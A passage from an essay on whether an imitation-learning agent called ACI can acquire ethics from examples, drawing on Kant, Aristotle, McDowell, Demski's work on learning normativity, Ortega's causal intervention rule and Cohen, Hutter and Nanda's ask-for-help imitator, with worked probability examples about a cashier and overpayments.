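Kant is right that judging an example takes something besides that example, but this may not have to be a principle known independently of all experience, because other examples might do. An ACI agent could leave out the false reference, predict from the remaining entries what Ruth would have done, and flag the entry because it disagrees with the prediction. This would catch an isolated lapse, but it would also flag an isolated act of unusual goodness, such as the day Ruth gave up a long-planned holiday to sit with a dying man. It would also miss a fault that runs through the whole record. If Ruth had always kept her word to men and broken it to women,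 the agent would predict each broken promise from the others and flag none of them.

Olson, who works on machine ethics, describes this dependence as luck. A system that learns norms only from evidence about what people do or approve of can behave ethically only if it happens to receive the right evidence. Olson proposes adding moral guard rails, which are basic norms the system holds without relying on such evidence. Olson also proposes using research on the moral–conventional distinction to help measure how much a system relies on luck. People tend to think that hitting a stranger would be wrong even where custom allowed it, but that the right clothes for a funeral depend on custom. A tester could give a system the record of a town where everyone breaks promises to foreigners, and see whether the system adopts this practice as readily as the town's table manners.

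Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, gives practice a much larger role than Kant does. We become just by doing just acts, as people become builders by building. But playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why learners need a teacher. Aristotle separates good practice from bad by the judgement of a person of practical wisdom, which he doesn't expect to be exact. In particular cases, people have to work out for themselves what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do.

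### Doing right and understanding why

Aristotle also separates doing a just act from acting justly. Someone can write a grammatical sentence by chance or from dictation without being a grammarian. To act justly, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. An agent could pass the test of familiar cases without meeting any of these conditions.

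ACI has one advantage over AIXI here, which is that it returns the drill without expecting a reward, so the act isn't a means to something else. But lacking an ulterior motive isn't the same as choosing an act for its own sake, since a vending machine has no ulterior motives either. Probability matching also gives the agent a weak character, because it will sometimes act on dishonest policies that still have weight.

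Burnyeat's (1980) reading of Aristotle in *Aristotle on learning to be good* raises a more basic difficulty. He contrasts "the that", the knowledge that a certain act is just, with "the because", an understanding of why it is. On this reading, we first learn "the that" by doing just acts under guidance until we come to enjoy them as just, not by induction from a series of instances. A child who has shared her belongings in this way can say "I have learned that it is just to share" and mean it in a way that a child who has only heard it from a parent can't. "The because" comes later, through reflection, and completes practical wisdom. Smith (1988) notes that, for Burnyeat, habituation supplies knowledge as well as habits of choice.

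ACI learns only by induction, so if Burnyeat and Aristotle are right, it lacks the ordinary route even to "the that". This may matter less if pleasure is only how people come to notice what is worth doing, since a machine might detect it by some other means. It matters more if enjoying just acts is part of being just, because ACI has nothing that corresponds to that enjoyment. Aristotle leans towards this second view, since he holds that a man who abstains from bodily pleasures but resents doing so is still self-indulgent.

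Burnyeat's account has its own difficulty, because beginners often don't enjoy keeping a promise that requires sacrifice. Hampson, in *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle*, denies that learners must already act from virtuous motives to acquire virtuous dispositions. On this view, an agent could start by copying acts without the right motives. But some later part of its training would have to produce those motives, and after the first example ACI only adjusts the weights of policies.

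The philosopher Alison Hills draws a related distinction between correct moral belief and moral understanding. Someone can know from a trustworthy friend that it's wrong to write the false reference. To understand why it's wrong, they must grasp the reasons well enough to explain the judgement in their own words and to draw the right conclusion in a similar case. An ACI agent that wrote only honest references would have something like the correct belief. If it also handled similar cases correctly, that would be some evidence of understanding. But the model doesn't require the agent to explain its acts, and if Ruth's record included her explanations, the agent would learn to predict those too. A tester would then need to know whether the predicted explanation played any part in producing the act.

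### Conduct that no rulebook captures

An agent might pass the test of new cases by finding the correct rule. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, denies that a mature moral outlook can be reduced to rules. He argues that however subtle a code is, there would be cases where applying it mechanically would seem wrong even to the person who wrote it. He takes virtue to be a sensitivity to what a situation requires, rather like an ability to perceive. A kind person sees what kindness requires in a situation, and seeing it is reason enough to act.

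McDowell also argues that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the others. Being gentle with one person's feelings sometimes means denying someone else what they have a right to, so a kind person must be able to tell when fairness matters more. An agent also can't learn when to keep promises from examples of promises alone, because the false reference case depends on honesty and the injured child case depends on the duty to help. A record that covers only promise-keeping would leave out most of this, even if every entry were right.

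McDowell's argument does not quite exclude ACI, even though every hypothesis in ACI's mixture is a program, a rule that a machine can apply mechanically. His target is a set of principles that a person could state and apply. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the view that an agent can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, Armstrong treats human beings as algorithms with some randomness in them. If that is right, some program reproduces a virtuous person's judgements case by case, although it may be an enormous simulation that nobody would recognise as a code of conduct. The difficulty would then be the amount of experience ACI needed. If such a program took a million bits to describe and involved no randomness, the limit on ACI's total error would be about 693,000. That is a worst case, but it offers no reassurance to someone who can supply only a few thousand examples.

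Other philosophers think that McDowell gives principles too little credit. *Virtues and rules* argues that we very often reach our best moral judgements by asking how general principles bear on the case, and that sometimes we could not reach them any other way. Its example, which is close to Ruth's, is "I promised to be there, but this is an emergency." If the essay is right, then to pass the reasons test an agent might need to represent promises and emergencies as reasons in their own right, not just reproduce the resulting judgement. McDowell also draws on Wittgenstein's problem of how a finite run of behaviour could show which rule someone is following, which affects both principles and examples.

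### Learning when any correction may be wrong

ACI treats every precedent as right by definition. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, assumes instead that any single piece of feedback may be mistaken. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, or roughly what people mean by "should". He agrees with Pyinya that norms needn't maximise any set of values, because they result from complicated negotiation between people. But he denies that a learner can learn norms just by learning how people behave.

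Demski's main example is language. Children hear many mistakes and still learn to tell them from correct usage. Fluent speakers can't state all the rules of grammar, and the rules they can state have exceptions, yet they usually recognise an error when they hear one. They are better at recognising correct usage than at producing it, so they can correct themselves. Demski sees this as a way for a learner to surpass its teachers. In Ruth's case, a successful learner would keep promises as Ruth does on her good days, and leave out the false reference without anyone having to remove it.

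One technique he considers is virtual evidence, in which a teacher specifies only how strongly an example counts for a conclusion. Suppose the rest of Ruth's record implies a 5 per cent probability that the false reference was right, or odds of 1 to 19. If the reference's presence in the record counts four to one in favour, the odds become 4 to 19 and the probability rises to about 17 per cent. Later examples of honesty could lower it again. ACI would instead treat the same entry as certainly right.

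Demski thinks stronger evidence is needed. A learner should also be able to reinterpret feedback, for instance by learning that a teacher's judgements are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". The compilers of Ruth's record may be too lenient when her friends are involved, and a learner that worked this out could give all such entries less weight. His follow-up post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, describes this kind of learning as recovering from errors in the input.

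Demski also wants people to be able to criticise how an agent reaches its answers, which bears on the reasons test. In Solomonoff induction, someone who finds a bad program in the mixture can in principle delete it, but the deletion doesn't generalise to similar programs. Suppose two programs begin with the same bits, but one keeps promises only when neighbours are present and the other only when cameras are. Each has 25 per cent of the weight, and an honest program has the remaining 50. Deleting the program about neighbours raises the one about cameras to 33 per cent, because the remaining weights must again add up to one. A sensible learner would instead become more suspicious of the program about cameras. He would like the system to learn what makes a hypothesis bad, but finds it hard to arrange this without a top-level judge that cannot itself be corrected.

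Demski's first attempt at a solution builds on quantilisers, which choose at random among the best-scoring few per cent of outputs from a safe distribution, so they never rely completely on their own scoring. His version would learn the scoring method, the safe distribution and the percentage by the same process. He offers it only as a proof of concept.

Under the agenda, behaviour, stated rules and human judgements are all evidence about what is correct, but none of them defines it. This helps make the wrong-examples test meaningful, but leaves open what correctness is. Jérémy, who consulted Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, points out in a review that the post assumes there is a correct behaviour to learn, whereas a language has no single correct usage. Demski notes that a Bayesian with the right starting probabilities can learn without a trusted standard. However, people who try to teach those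 probabilities can also make mistakes.

### What different theories of ethics would require

Four theories of the nature of moral judgements differ on what makes a judgement correct. The tests are new, so we have to infer from each theory's main claim what it would require. All four would require the agent to act rightly in both familiar and new cases, but they differ on the remaining tests.

| Theory | What calling the false reference wrong amounts to | What would give Ruth's record authority |
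|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Stating a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes | Evidence that Ruth is usually right about such facts |
| Constructivism | Claiming that people who reasoned properly would reject any rule that allowed it | The result of the same reasoning, applied to her record |
| Expressivism | Expressing disapproval of it | Our own considered approval of how she lives |
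| Relativism | Stating that it breaks the norms of a particular society | Her standing as a good representative of those norms |

A realist would require all five tests, at least if acquiring ethics means coming to know moral facts, because an agent that matches those facts by luck doesn't know them. Greater intelligence wouldn't replace good examples. Armstrong, who sets the dispute over realism aside, argues that high intelligence alone constrains an agent's final goals very little. He also reports an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all others. If Gewirth were right, moral principles would bind ACI because it is an agent, and Ruth's example would have no special authority.

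Constructivists, many of whom follow Kant, would put most weight on reasons and authority. They would want the agent to respond to considerations that people could justify to one another. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends McDowell against the Kantian demand and concludes that ordinary moral reasons don't need to be grounded in Reason. On that view, "I promised" would be a complete reason to return the drill, though the makers would still have to explain why they trust Ruth to notice when it applies.

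For an expressivist, the central test is whether the agent has attitudes that move it to act. McDowell describes a similar objection to his own view. The objection is that perceiving a situation is never enough to produce action, and the will must add something. ACI has dispositions to act, but it has no attitude separate from its predictions that would let it disapprove of an entry in its own record. An expressivist could therefore require ACI to pass the wrong-examples test and expect it to fail. The authority test would also change, because the makers would be declaring and defending their own commitments instead of offering evidence about moral facts.

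Relativism suits ACI best. A relativist could do without the reasons test if the society in question judged people only by their conduct, and could settle authority by showing where the examples came from. But a society's norms differ from what its members do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that people can criticise and change their community's norms, and Hadfield's *Alignment is social* (2025) argues that AI systems should adapt to such changes instead of relying on fixed documents. Ruth's neighbours could condemn the false reference by norms they already share, or come to condemn it later, so the wrong-examples test is useful to a relativist too. ACI's standard would be enough only for someone who believed that the norms consist entirely of Ruth's record.

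## When does learning from examples carry over to the agent's own actions?

An agent that accurately predicts a record of right conduct may still act wrongly, even if we accept the record as the whole standard. Unlike a passive predictor, an agent adds its own actions to the history from which it predicts. If it treats those actions as further examples, it can become certain of a policy that nobody showed it.

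### How an agent confirms its own guesses

Suppose an agent has two policies for small overpayments, each with half the weight. The honest policy hands the money back 90 per cent of the time, and the grasping policy does so 10 per cent of the time. The agent draws a policy at random and, as it happens, hands the money back. If it then updates by Bayes' rule on its own action, the weight of the honest policy becomes

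$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9$$

The agent has learned nothing from the world in the meantime, since no customer reacted and no cashier demonstrated anything. If the agent had kept the money, which was equally likely, the same calculation would have given 90 per cent probability to the policy of keeping it.

From then on, each act makes similar acts more likely. Handing money back multiplies the odds in favour of the honest policy by nine, and keeping money divides them by nine. After one honest act, the next has an 82 per cent chance of being honest, and if it is, the weight of the honest policy rises to 98.8 per cent.

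An agent that goes on like this produces any given series of actions with the same probability as an agent that tosses a coin once to choose a policy and then always follows it. If the coin picks the honest policy, ten actions will typically include nine honest ones and one exception, which puts the odds in favour of that policy at $9^8$, or about 43 million, to one. So the agent always ends up certain of one of the two policies, but which one is random. The probability that it settles on a policy equals that policy's starting weight. If the correct policy starts with 30 per cent of the weight, the agent has a 30 per cent chance of settling on it.

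An agent that counts its own actions as evidence does become consistent. In the earlier example, where "hand back every overpayment" has 8/9 of the weight and "hand back £5 or more and keep anything smaller" has 1/9, it treats every later £2 overpayment as it treated the first. The expected number of mistakes is the same as with fixed weights, but one agent in nine now keeps the £2 every time, instead of every agent keeping it occasionally.

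The agent also becomes harder to correct. Suppose it keeps a first overpayment of £2 and counts this as an example, and a cashier then shows it that a £3 overpayment should be returned. The agent's act has ruled out "hand back every overpayment", and the demonstration rules out "keep anything under £5". Some longer policy survives in the full mixture, perhaps "hand back everything except £2", which includes the agent's mistake in the pattern it imitates.

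### What ACI's supervised stages repair

Natural ACI learns from every action in its record, so nothing in its definition prevents it from confirming its own habits. Natural selection corrects some of these habits, but those that make no difference to survival can become fixed by chance.

Artificial ACI does better because only actions from supervised stages affect the policy weights. While the agent works alone, the weights stay at 8/9 and 1/9 whatever it does. This removes the false learning, but the agent keeps making its one mistake in nine until someone gives it another example.

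The difficulty returns when people review what the agent did alone and save the right actions as new examples. If only one action was right, the review supplies information. An agent that hands back a £2 overpayment and gets a reviewer's approval learns something about £2 overpayments. But suppose the agent may greet customers with either "hello" or "good morning", and one policy says "hello" 90 per cent of the time while another says it 10 per cent of the time. The reviewers approve of both greetings and save whichever one the agent used. The saved greetings shift the weights towards one policy exactly as unreviewed ones would, although approval was certain either way and so carried no information.

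This is harmless for greetings, but a policy in ACI covers all of the agent's conduct. If the policy that favours "hello" also includes keeping small overpayments, a run of approved greetings makes the agent more likely to keep money, which no reviewer approved. The reviewers could avoid this by recording what they would have done in each situation, so that the recorded action comes from a person instead of the agent's own random draw.

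### The difference between choosing and observing

The supervised stages affect only the policy weights, so an agent's own actions can still distort its beliefs about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how with a game of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in a record of the expert's games every opened box contains a prize. An agent that learns from this record, but doesn't know where the prize is, picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, when the true probability is one half.

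The error arises because the location of the prize caused the expert's choice but not the agent's. Statisticians call a hidden common cause of an action and its outcome a confounder. At the till, an experienced cashier might keep back £2 because she recognises a customer who always leaves that amount for the charity box. An agent that doesn't recognise anyone, and keeps £2 by chance, could infer from its own act that this customer meant to donate it.

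Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. A noisy expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each other lever 10 per cent. The agent knows these probabilities but not which lever is best, and it imitates the expert for twenty rounds. When the agent counted its own pulls as evidence, two runs out of three settled on a wrong lever. In one of them it pulled lever 3 nineteen times, even though it won only five times in the whole run. When it counted only the payouts, all three runs moved towards the best lever.

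Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain why the agent gets stuck. A pull of lever 3 is six times as likely if lever 3 is the best as it is if lever 1 is, and a failure to pay is a third as likely. An agent that counts both its own pull and the result as evidence therefore doubles its odds on lever 3 against lever 1 every time lever 3 pays nothing. If it counted only the result, it would cut those odds to a third.

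The error disappears if the agent can observe everything that the expert's choice depended on. In the game of boxes, for example, it doesn't occur if the right box has a visible label. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small in many practical domains, because the observations already reveal most of what matters.

Ortega and Braun (2009) propose a remedy in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*. They consider a designer who has a good policy for each of several possible environments but doesn't know which one the agent will face. The designer can mix the policies and update their weights by Bayes' rule, but Ortega and Braun argue that the agent's own outputs shouldn't count as data in these updates. They compare the agent to a statistician who draws simulated data from her own model. She would never feed those data back into the model as new measurements,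 but if she sent them to a source that replied, the reply would be a genuine measurement.

Ortega and Braun's solution, the Bayesian control rule, uses Judea Pearl's causal distinction between observing a variable and setting it. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but not if someone pushed the needle down by hand. In the same way, an action the agent has chosen isn't evidence about its environment. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008), they state that under mild assumptions the rule converges to the policy best suited to the environment.

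Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, applies the rule to a mixture of the kind Solomonoff used. Each hypothesis $p$ is a program that generates a complete history. It gives a probability $\nu_p(a_k \mid h_{k-1})$ to each action, given the history so far, and a probability $\nu_p(o_k \mid h_{k-1},a_k)$ to each observation that follows. The probability of the whole history is the product of all these factors:

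$$\nu_p(h_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\,\nu_p(o_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k)$$

Ordinary updating would multiply the program's weight by this product. But the agent itself set the actions, so Ortega replaces every action factor with 1, for all programs alike. Only the observation factors remain, and they give what he calls the intervention posterior:

$$w(p\mid h_t)=\frac{w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k)}{\sum_q w(q)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_q(o_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k)}$$

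The agent then chooses its next action by probability matching under these weights:

$$P(a_{t+1}=a\mid h_t)=\sum_p w(p\mid h_t)\,\nu_p(a\mid h_t)$$

The formula resembles the one for ACI's first version, but its hypotheses generate observations as well as actions. If a hypothesis predicts that customers won't mind losing £2, and they complain, it loses weight, so its tendency to keep the money has less influence on the agent's actions. In ACI, a policy predicts only actions, so a complaint doesn't reduce its weight.

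A demonstration is an observation in Ortega's scheme, because someone other than the agent produced it. It therefore counts as evidence in full.

### From watching to acting

The intervention posterior stops self-confirmation, but it isn't enough for the agent to learn how to act. The honest and grasping policies might come from two programs that agree on everything the world does and differ only in what the agent does. No observation can then distinguish them, so each keeps half the weight forever.

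Learning from demonstrations doesn't automatically carry over to the agent's own actions. Suppose a light at the till is green when the cashier serves and red when the agent does. The program "hand money back" fits every demonstration, but so does "hand money back under a green light and keep it under a red one". The agent never sees a demonstration under a red light, and its own actions there don't count as evidence. In the older work, designers usually avoided this problem by pairing each possible environment with the best policy for it, so an agent that learned which environment it was in also learned how to act. But defining the best policy requires an objective, which an agent without fixed goals doesn't have.

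Ortega's answer is to keep the agent from knowing in advance who will act. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines whether the cashier or the agent handles each overpayment, and the agent must settle on its prediction before it learns the result. If the cashier acts, the agent sees a demonstration. If the agent acts, the right action, for the purposes of the theorem, is what the cashier would have done. Ortega calls that action counterfactual because nobody observes it.

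The proof compares the mixture $M$ with the true source $\mu$, which generates everything the world contributes, including the cashier's actions. At slot $i$, the mixture's expected shortfall is

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid h_i)}{M(a\mid h_i)}\right]$$

where the average is over the actions that the cashier might take. If the cashier is certain to return the £2 and the mixture gives that action a probability of 8/9, the shortfall is ln(9/8), or about 0.12. The unit is the nat, which is to natural logarithms what the bit is to logarithms with base 2.

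As in Solomonoff's convergence bound, the mixture's expected total shortfall over everything the world writes is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the starting weight of $\mu$. The slots that the cashier fills are part of what the world writes, so the expected total shortfall on those slots is also at most $\ln(1/w)$.

The slots that the agent fills need another step, which Ortega calls the transfer lemma. The shortfall at a slot depends only on the history before it, so it has the same value whoever fills the slot. If the agent fills a slot with probability $\rho$, the slot adds $\rho\Delta_i$ on average to the agent's total and $(1-\rho)\Delta_i$ to the cashier's. With the same $\rho$ at every slot, the agent's total is therefore exactly $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times the cashier's, and Ortega obtains

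$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_i \text{ at slots the agent fills}\big]\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The coin may also vary from slot to slot, as long as the ratio $\rho/(1-\rho)$ stays below some fixed limit. That limit then replaces the ratio in the bound.

Suppose the cashier would always do one definite thing, and the mixture gives that thing probability $p$. The agent then does something else with probability $1-p$, which is at most $\ln(1/p)$, the shortfall at that slot. So the expected number of mistakes over an endless series of slots is no larger than the bound above.

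If a target rule is 100 bits long and the rest of the world adds nothing to the length of the program, the budget is 100 ln 2, or about 69 nats.

| Share of slots the agent fills | Multiplier | Most mistakes to expect, ever |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 69 |
| 90% | 9 | 624 |
| 99% | 99 | 6,862 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 69,245 |

If the cashier's behaviour varies, as with the greetings, the agent can only try to match the cashier's probabilities. Ortega shows that the expected number of slots at which their probabilities differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the bound divided by $2\varepsilon^2$. For a difference of 0.1, this limit is about 3,470 slots if the agent fills half of all slots and about 31,200 if it fills nine in ten.

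The assumption about the rest of the world is generous, because the budget depends on the starting weight of the program for everything the world writes, including the customers, not just on the length of the cashier's rule. If that program is a million bits long, the first line of the table becomes 693,000 and the second about 6.2 million. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound for labels depends only on the labelling rule and might improve on these figures, but Ortega's proof doesn't use a bound of this kind.

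Ortega concludes from the theorem that, for any function from prompts to actions that a computer can calculate, there is a world in which the agent learns it with finitely many large errors. In that world, each prompt comes up infinitely often and new ones keep appearing, so after some point the agent must also be right about prompts it has never seen, which it couldn't do from a memorised list of answers. The function may use different rules for different kinds of prompt. Ortega's examples include following a written constitution, apologising when the situation calls for it, obeying a hard safety limit and maximising a reward. So an agent could learn one rule for overpayments and another for promises without a common goal behind them.

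However, Ortega constructs each of these worlds to suit the learner, with prompts that keep coming and somebody who keeps demonstrating. The result shows that such an agent can in principle learn any computable rule of conduct, but not that it would do so in an ordinary shop.

### What the theorem leaves out

The bound counts every mistake equally, whether the agent keeps £2 or leaves customers in a burning shop. A bound of 69 expected mistakes would be excellent if they all involved small sums at the till, but under the theorem they could all be as serious as leaving customers in a fire. The theorem also assumes that the agent will fill infinitely many slots. An agent whose first mistake burns down the shop can't do this, so the theorem doesn't cover the mistakes that matter most.

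The theorem also doesn't limit when the last mistake can happen. Fires are rare, so an agent could serve customers for ten years without a mistake and still make most of its mistakes about fires after that. Nobody watching the agent could tell how many more mistakes the theorem allows.

The bound also requires the cashier to keep demonstrating forever. As the agent's share of the slots approaches 100 per cent, the multiplier grows without limit, and at 100 per cent there is no bound. In the example with weights of 8/9 and 1/9, if the demonstrations end before anyone overpays by £2, no later event distinguishes the two policies, so the agent keeps about 111 of every thousand later £2 overpayments.

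Finally, the coin must be fair in a particular sense. Ortega describes two ways it can fail. First, the choice of who acts may depend on something that also affects the demonstrator's action but that the agent can't see. Suppose a manager knows which customers are fraudsters and takes over whenever one of them asks for a refund. The agent sees the manager refuse repeatedly, and learns to refuse honest customers. Second, the agent may be able to tell in advance that it will have to act, as with the red light. Solomonoff's weights offer some protection here, because a program that behaves differently under a red light is longer. If it takes 12 extra bits, it has about one part in 4,097 of the weight. But that share never shrinks, so over a million slots the agent would still keep the money about 244 times, and the total would keep growing.

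Artificial ACI's design almost guarantees that it fails this condition, because the agent will usually have some sign of which stage it is in, if only because its own program is now choosing the actions. Ortega's theorem therefore supports a variant of ACI in which demonstrations and independent actions alternate unpredictably, but it doesn't cover the version Pyinya describes.

Ortega writes that his results are not safety guarantees, because they control how far the agent departs from the demonstrated continuation but not what happens when the agent carries it out.

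### Asking when unsure

An agent that may ask for help has a way to avoid some of these mistakes. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda design an imitator that hands a decision back to the demonstrator when it is uncertain. Its hypotheses are policies, as in ACI, and only the demonstrator's actions change their weights:

$$w(\pi\mid h)\;\propto\; w(\pi)\prod_{k\,:\,\text{demonstrator acted}}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})$$

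The imitator can't confirm its own guesses, because its own actions don't appear in the product. Excluding them is an exact form of the rule that artificial ACI needs.

To choose cautiously, the imitator first collects the leading policies, those whose weight is at least a small fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all policies that are at least as likely. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading policy gives that action. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the imitator's probability of asking.

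With the honest and grasping policies at equal weight, the lowest probability that either policy gives to handing the money back is 10 per cent, and the same is true of keeping it. The imitator therefore acts alone 20 per cent of the time and asks the other 80 per cent. For the first £2 overpayment, the probability of keeping the money is zero under "hand back every overpayment", and the probability of returning it is zero under "keep anything under £5". Both minimums are zero, so the imitator always asks. Once the cashier has handed the money back, only one policy is left and the imitator doesn't need to ask again. ACI would have had a one-in-nine chance of keeping the money.

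As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the leading ones, the minimum probability they give an action can't exceed the probability that the demonstrator would take it. So if the demonstrator would never leave customers in a fire, the imitator never does so on its own initiative. The chance that the true policy ever drops out of the leading group is at most $\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight, and the designer can reduce this bound by choosing a smaller $\alpha$.

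Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also compare the imitator's whole history with how events would have unfolded if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Ortega's theorem only compares each action with what the demonstrator would have done at that point, even if the agent's earlier mistakes created the situation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event that would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting stays unlikely when the imitator acts, provided that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it.

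The paper tests the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible policies and ran for 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 would normally involve a recommendation. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or in roughly 4 per cent of those cases, and no client left.

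The proven guarantees are far weaker than this performance. If all half-million policies start with equal weight, the chance of losing the true one is at most about five in a billion at the paper's value of $\alpha$. But the limit on asking, which bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step, is about $2\times10^{50}$. The bound on unlikely events is also extremely loose. Over the length of the simulation, it applies only to events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 26 billion billion zeros after the decimal point. The paper calls the dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and leaves open whether it can be improved. In practice, the simple argument from minimum probabilities gives more protection, because it rules out anything the demonstrator would never do.

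That argument requires the true policy to be among the hypotheses, which the authors concede will often be unrealistic. A designer must also choose $\alpha$ well below the true policy's starting weight, without knowing which policy that is. The demonstrator has to remain available too, because the imitator asks for help less and less often but may never stop. It is most likely to ask in a situation it hasn't met before, such as a fire in the shop, when the cashier may have no time to answer.

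Ortega's approach requires continued demonstrations at random moments and allows some mistakes while the agent learns. With Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's approach, the imitator chooses when to ask for help, so someone must be available to answer, but it usually asks when it is uncertain instead of guessing. An artificial ACI agent could adopt their rule without acquiring a reward or a goal, though it would no longer act alone when its leading policies disagreed.

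### Agents that predict themselves and keep a reward

Counting one's own actions as evidence isn't always a mistake. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that does this. The same rule would lead to self-confirmation in ACI, but Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest estimated reward instead of drawing one from its mixture of policies.

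Suppose that keeping the £2 brings a reward of 0 and handing it back brings 1, with no later consequences. Self-AIXI hands the money back whatever its policy weights are. The weight of the honest policy rises from 50 per cent to 90 and then to 98.8, as before, but this time the rewards determine which policy gains weight. If the rewards were swapped, the grasping policy would gain weight in the same way. The agent's actions contain information because it chooses them by comparing rewards, and by predicting them it stores the results of that comparison for later use.

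Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. When they compared practical approximations of the two agents, Self-AIXI's did better in three environments and equally well in two. But without a reward, the agent would have no way to rank its actions. If it drew them from the mixture instead, chance would again determine which policy prevailed. Self-AIXI's success is therefore no evidence that an agent without a reward can safely learn from its own actions.

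*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further and makes the agent part of the world it predicts. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent's actions are evidence about the rest of that universe. The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects that its copy will probably choose the same, so it cooperates. These agents also have a reward, and they cooperate because they expect to get more of it.

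An agent following Ortega's rule would discard that evidence. He compares his rule to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it brings about, whereas the embedded agents follow evidential decision theory, which also considers what the act indicates. The right treatment depends on what produced the action. In the game of boxes, the prize's location did not influence the agent's random choice, so the choice was no evidence about the prize. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program produces both choices, so each is evidence about the other. Ortega and colleagues stress that nobody can work out the effect of an intervention without knowing the causal structure. An ACI agent that keeps £2 could reasonably conclude that its copy in the next shop is doing the same, but it would have no new evidence that either of them was right.

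## Who or what decides which examples are right?

An ACI agent can learn what is right only from its examples, so someone or something must already have separated the right examples from the wrong ones. Pyinya thinks that learning from such examples also avoids an old philosophical problem about facts and values.

### From right examples to right actions

David Hume raised the is–ought problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He noticed that writers on morality would reason about what is the case and then, without comment, move to conclusions about what people ought to do. He asked how an ought could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Taken as a rule of logic, his point is that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what someone should do.

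Hume's rule needs a refinement. "The customer paid £2 too much" entails "Either the customer paid £2 too much or the cashier ought to sing", because an "either-or" sentence is true whenever its first half is. The logician Arthur Prior used an argument of this kind in 1960 to challenge the rule. Charles Pigden replied in 1989 that the "ought" in such arguments doesn't affect their validity. The example is still valid if we replace "ought to sing" with "owns a parrot". Hume's rule therefore applies only to conclusions in which replacing the moral word could make the argument invalid.

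Pyinya accepts the rule. *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function* concedes that nobody can derive an ought from an is, but maintains that an agent can derive the right thing to do from examples of doing the right thing. The rewritten chapter, *ACI 3 The Origin of Goals and Utility*, leaves this sentence out. It takes the judgement that the examples are right as given, whether natural selection, human control or anything else supplied it. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

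1. In every case in the record, the agent did the right thing.
2. Solomonoff induction predicts how the record would continue.
3. An action that continues a record of right actions is probably right.
4. So the action that Solomonoff induction predicts is probably right.

This argument doesn't break Hume's rule, because it starts with a claim about what was right. But it would be just as good if we replaced "right" with "profitable" throughout. The induction works the same way for any label, and everything moral in the conclusion comes from the people who applied the label "right". If we had a film of Ruth returning a ladder, we could see where the ladder went, but someone would still have to judge that she did the right thing, however much more film we had.

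Hume was writing about deduction, but induction also needs a moral assumption to get even a probable ought from the facts. Suppose we think it equally likely that returning a £2 overpayment is right and that keeping it is right. We then see a cashier return it. If we assume that cashiers do right nine times in ten, it is now 90 per cent likely that returning the money is right. If we assume that they do right half the time, the probability stays at 50 per cent, and if we assume one time in ten, it falls to 10 per cent. We saw the same thing in each case, so the conclusions differ because of what we assumed about how often cashiers do right, and that assumption already contains a moral judgement.

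Induction can therefore pass on norms but cannot originate them. Passing them on is still useful, since apprentices learn much good conduct from people who never explain it, and Ortega's theorem gives conditions under which an artificial agent could do the same. In a comment under *Beyond Rewards and Values*, Pyinya says that an agent can get new ethics only by inducing them from the old ones or by learning them from selection, in something like a supervised stage. Inducing them applies the old norms to further cases, while selection brings in a new judgement from outside the agent, whose source we can then ask about.

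### The caretaker and the filter

A commenter under the same post asked Pyinya this question. The commenter liked that ACI agents don't receive their notion of good and bad "from above", as AIXI does through its rewards, but objected that Pyinya had removed this outside source of ethics without replacing it. The commenter also said that the agent always looked back, had no "constructive foresight", and needed supervised stages that seemed like a patch and wouldn't scale.

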